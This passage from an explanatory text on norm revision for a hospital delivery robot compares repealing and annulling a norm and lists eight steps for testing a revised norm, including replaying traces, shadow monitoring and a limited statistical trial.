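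| | Repeal | Annulment |
|---|---|---|
| The entry at 10:40 | Still a violation | No longer a violation |
| A sanction for that entry | Stands | The hospital cancels it |
| A similar entry at 13:00 | Allowed | Allowed |

Repealing a norm does not fully settle what happens to duties that are still pending under it. If the pharmacy's delivery rule came into force for one order at 11:50 and the hospital repeals the rule at noon, the monitor's flag for that order is still set, and the hospital has to say whether to clear it.

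Annulment suits a norm that was a mistake from the beginning, such as one with a mistyped room number. A stricter norm should normally apply only from its start date, because otherwise the monitor would count entries that were allowed at the time as violations. Annulment does not undo training, so a robot that learned from penalties under the annulled norm will keep avoiding the room until someone retrains it.

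### Testing a revision before it takes effect

1. **Name the fault.** Write down which objective failed and which part of the norm should change: the condition, the behaviour, the deadline, an exception, the definition of a term or the sanction.
2. **Replay old traces.** Run the old and new norms on the same recordings and list every trace whose verdict changes. Ask nurses to judge a sample without telling them which norm gave which verdict.
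3. **Use fresh data.** Repeat the comparison on traces that played no part in the revision, including some from other wards or from a simulator with different norms in force.
4. **Let the agent adapt.** Replan or retrain the robot under the new norm, then verify its new policy. Measure deliveries as well as intrusions, and look for loopholes and conflicts with other norms.
5. **Test the switch.** In the simulator, change the norm while the robot is in a doorway, in the middle of a delivery and under a pending duty.
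6. **Monitor without enforcing.** Let the monitor apply the new norm on the ward while the robot still follows the old one. This shows how often the monitor cannot decide, and how many alarms staff would have to deal with.
7. **Run a limited trial.** Fix the conditions for success and for stopping in advance. Even if the robot never intrudes, the hospital needs about 1,500 visits to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500. At 40 visits a day, that takes more than five weeks.
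8. **Record the change.** Log the version, the start date, the treatment of pending duties and the reason for the revision, and keep the old norm and policy ready in case the trial fails.
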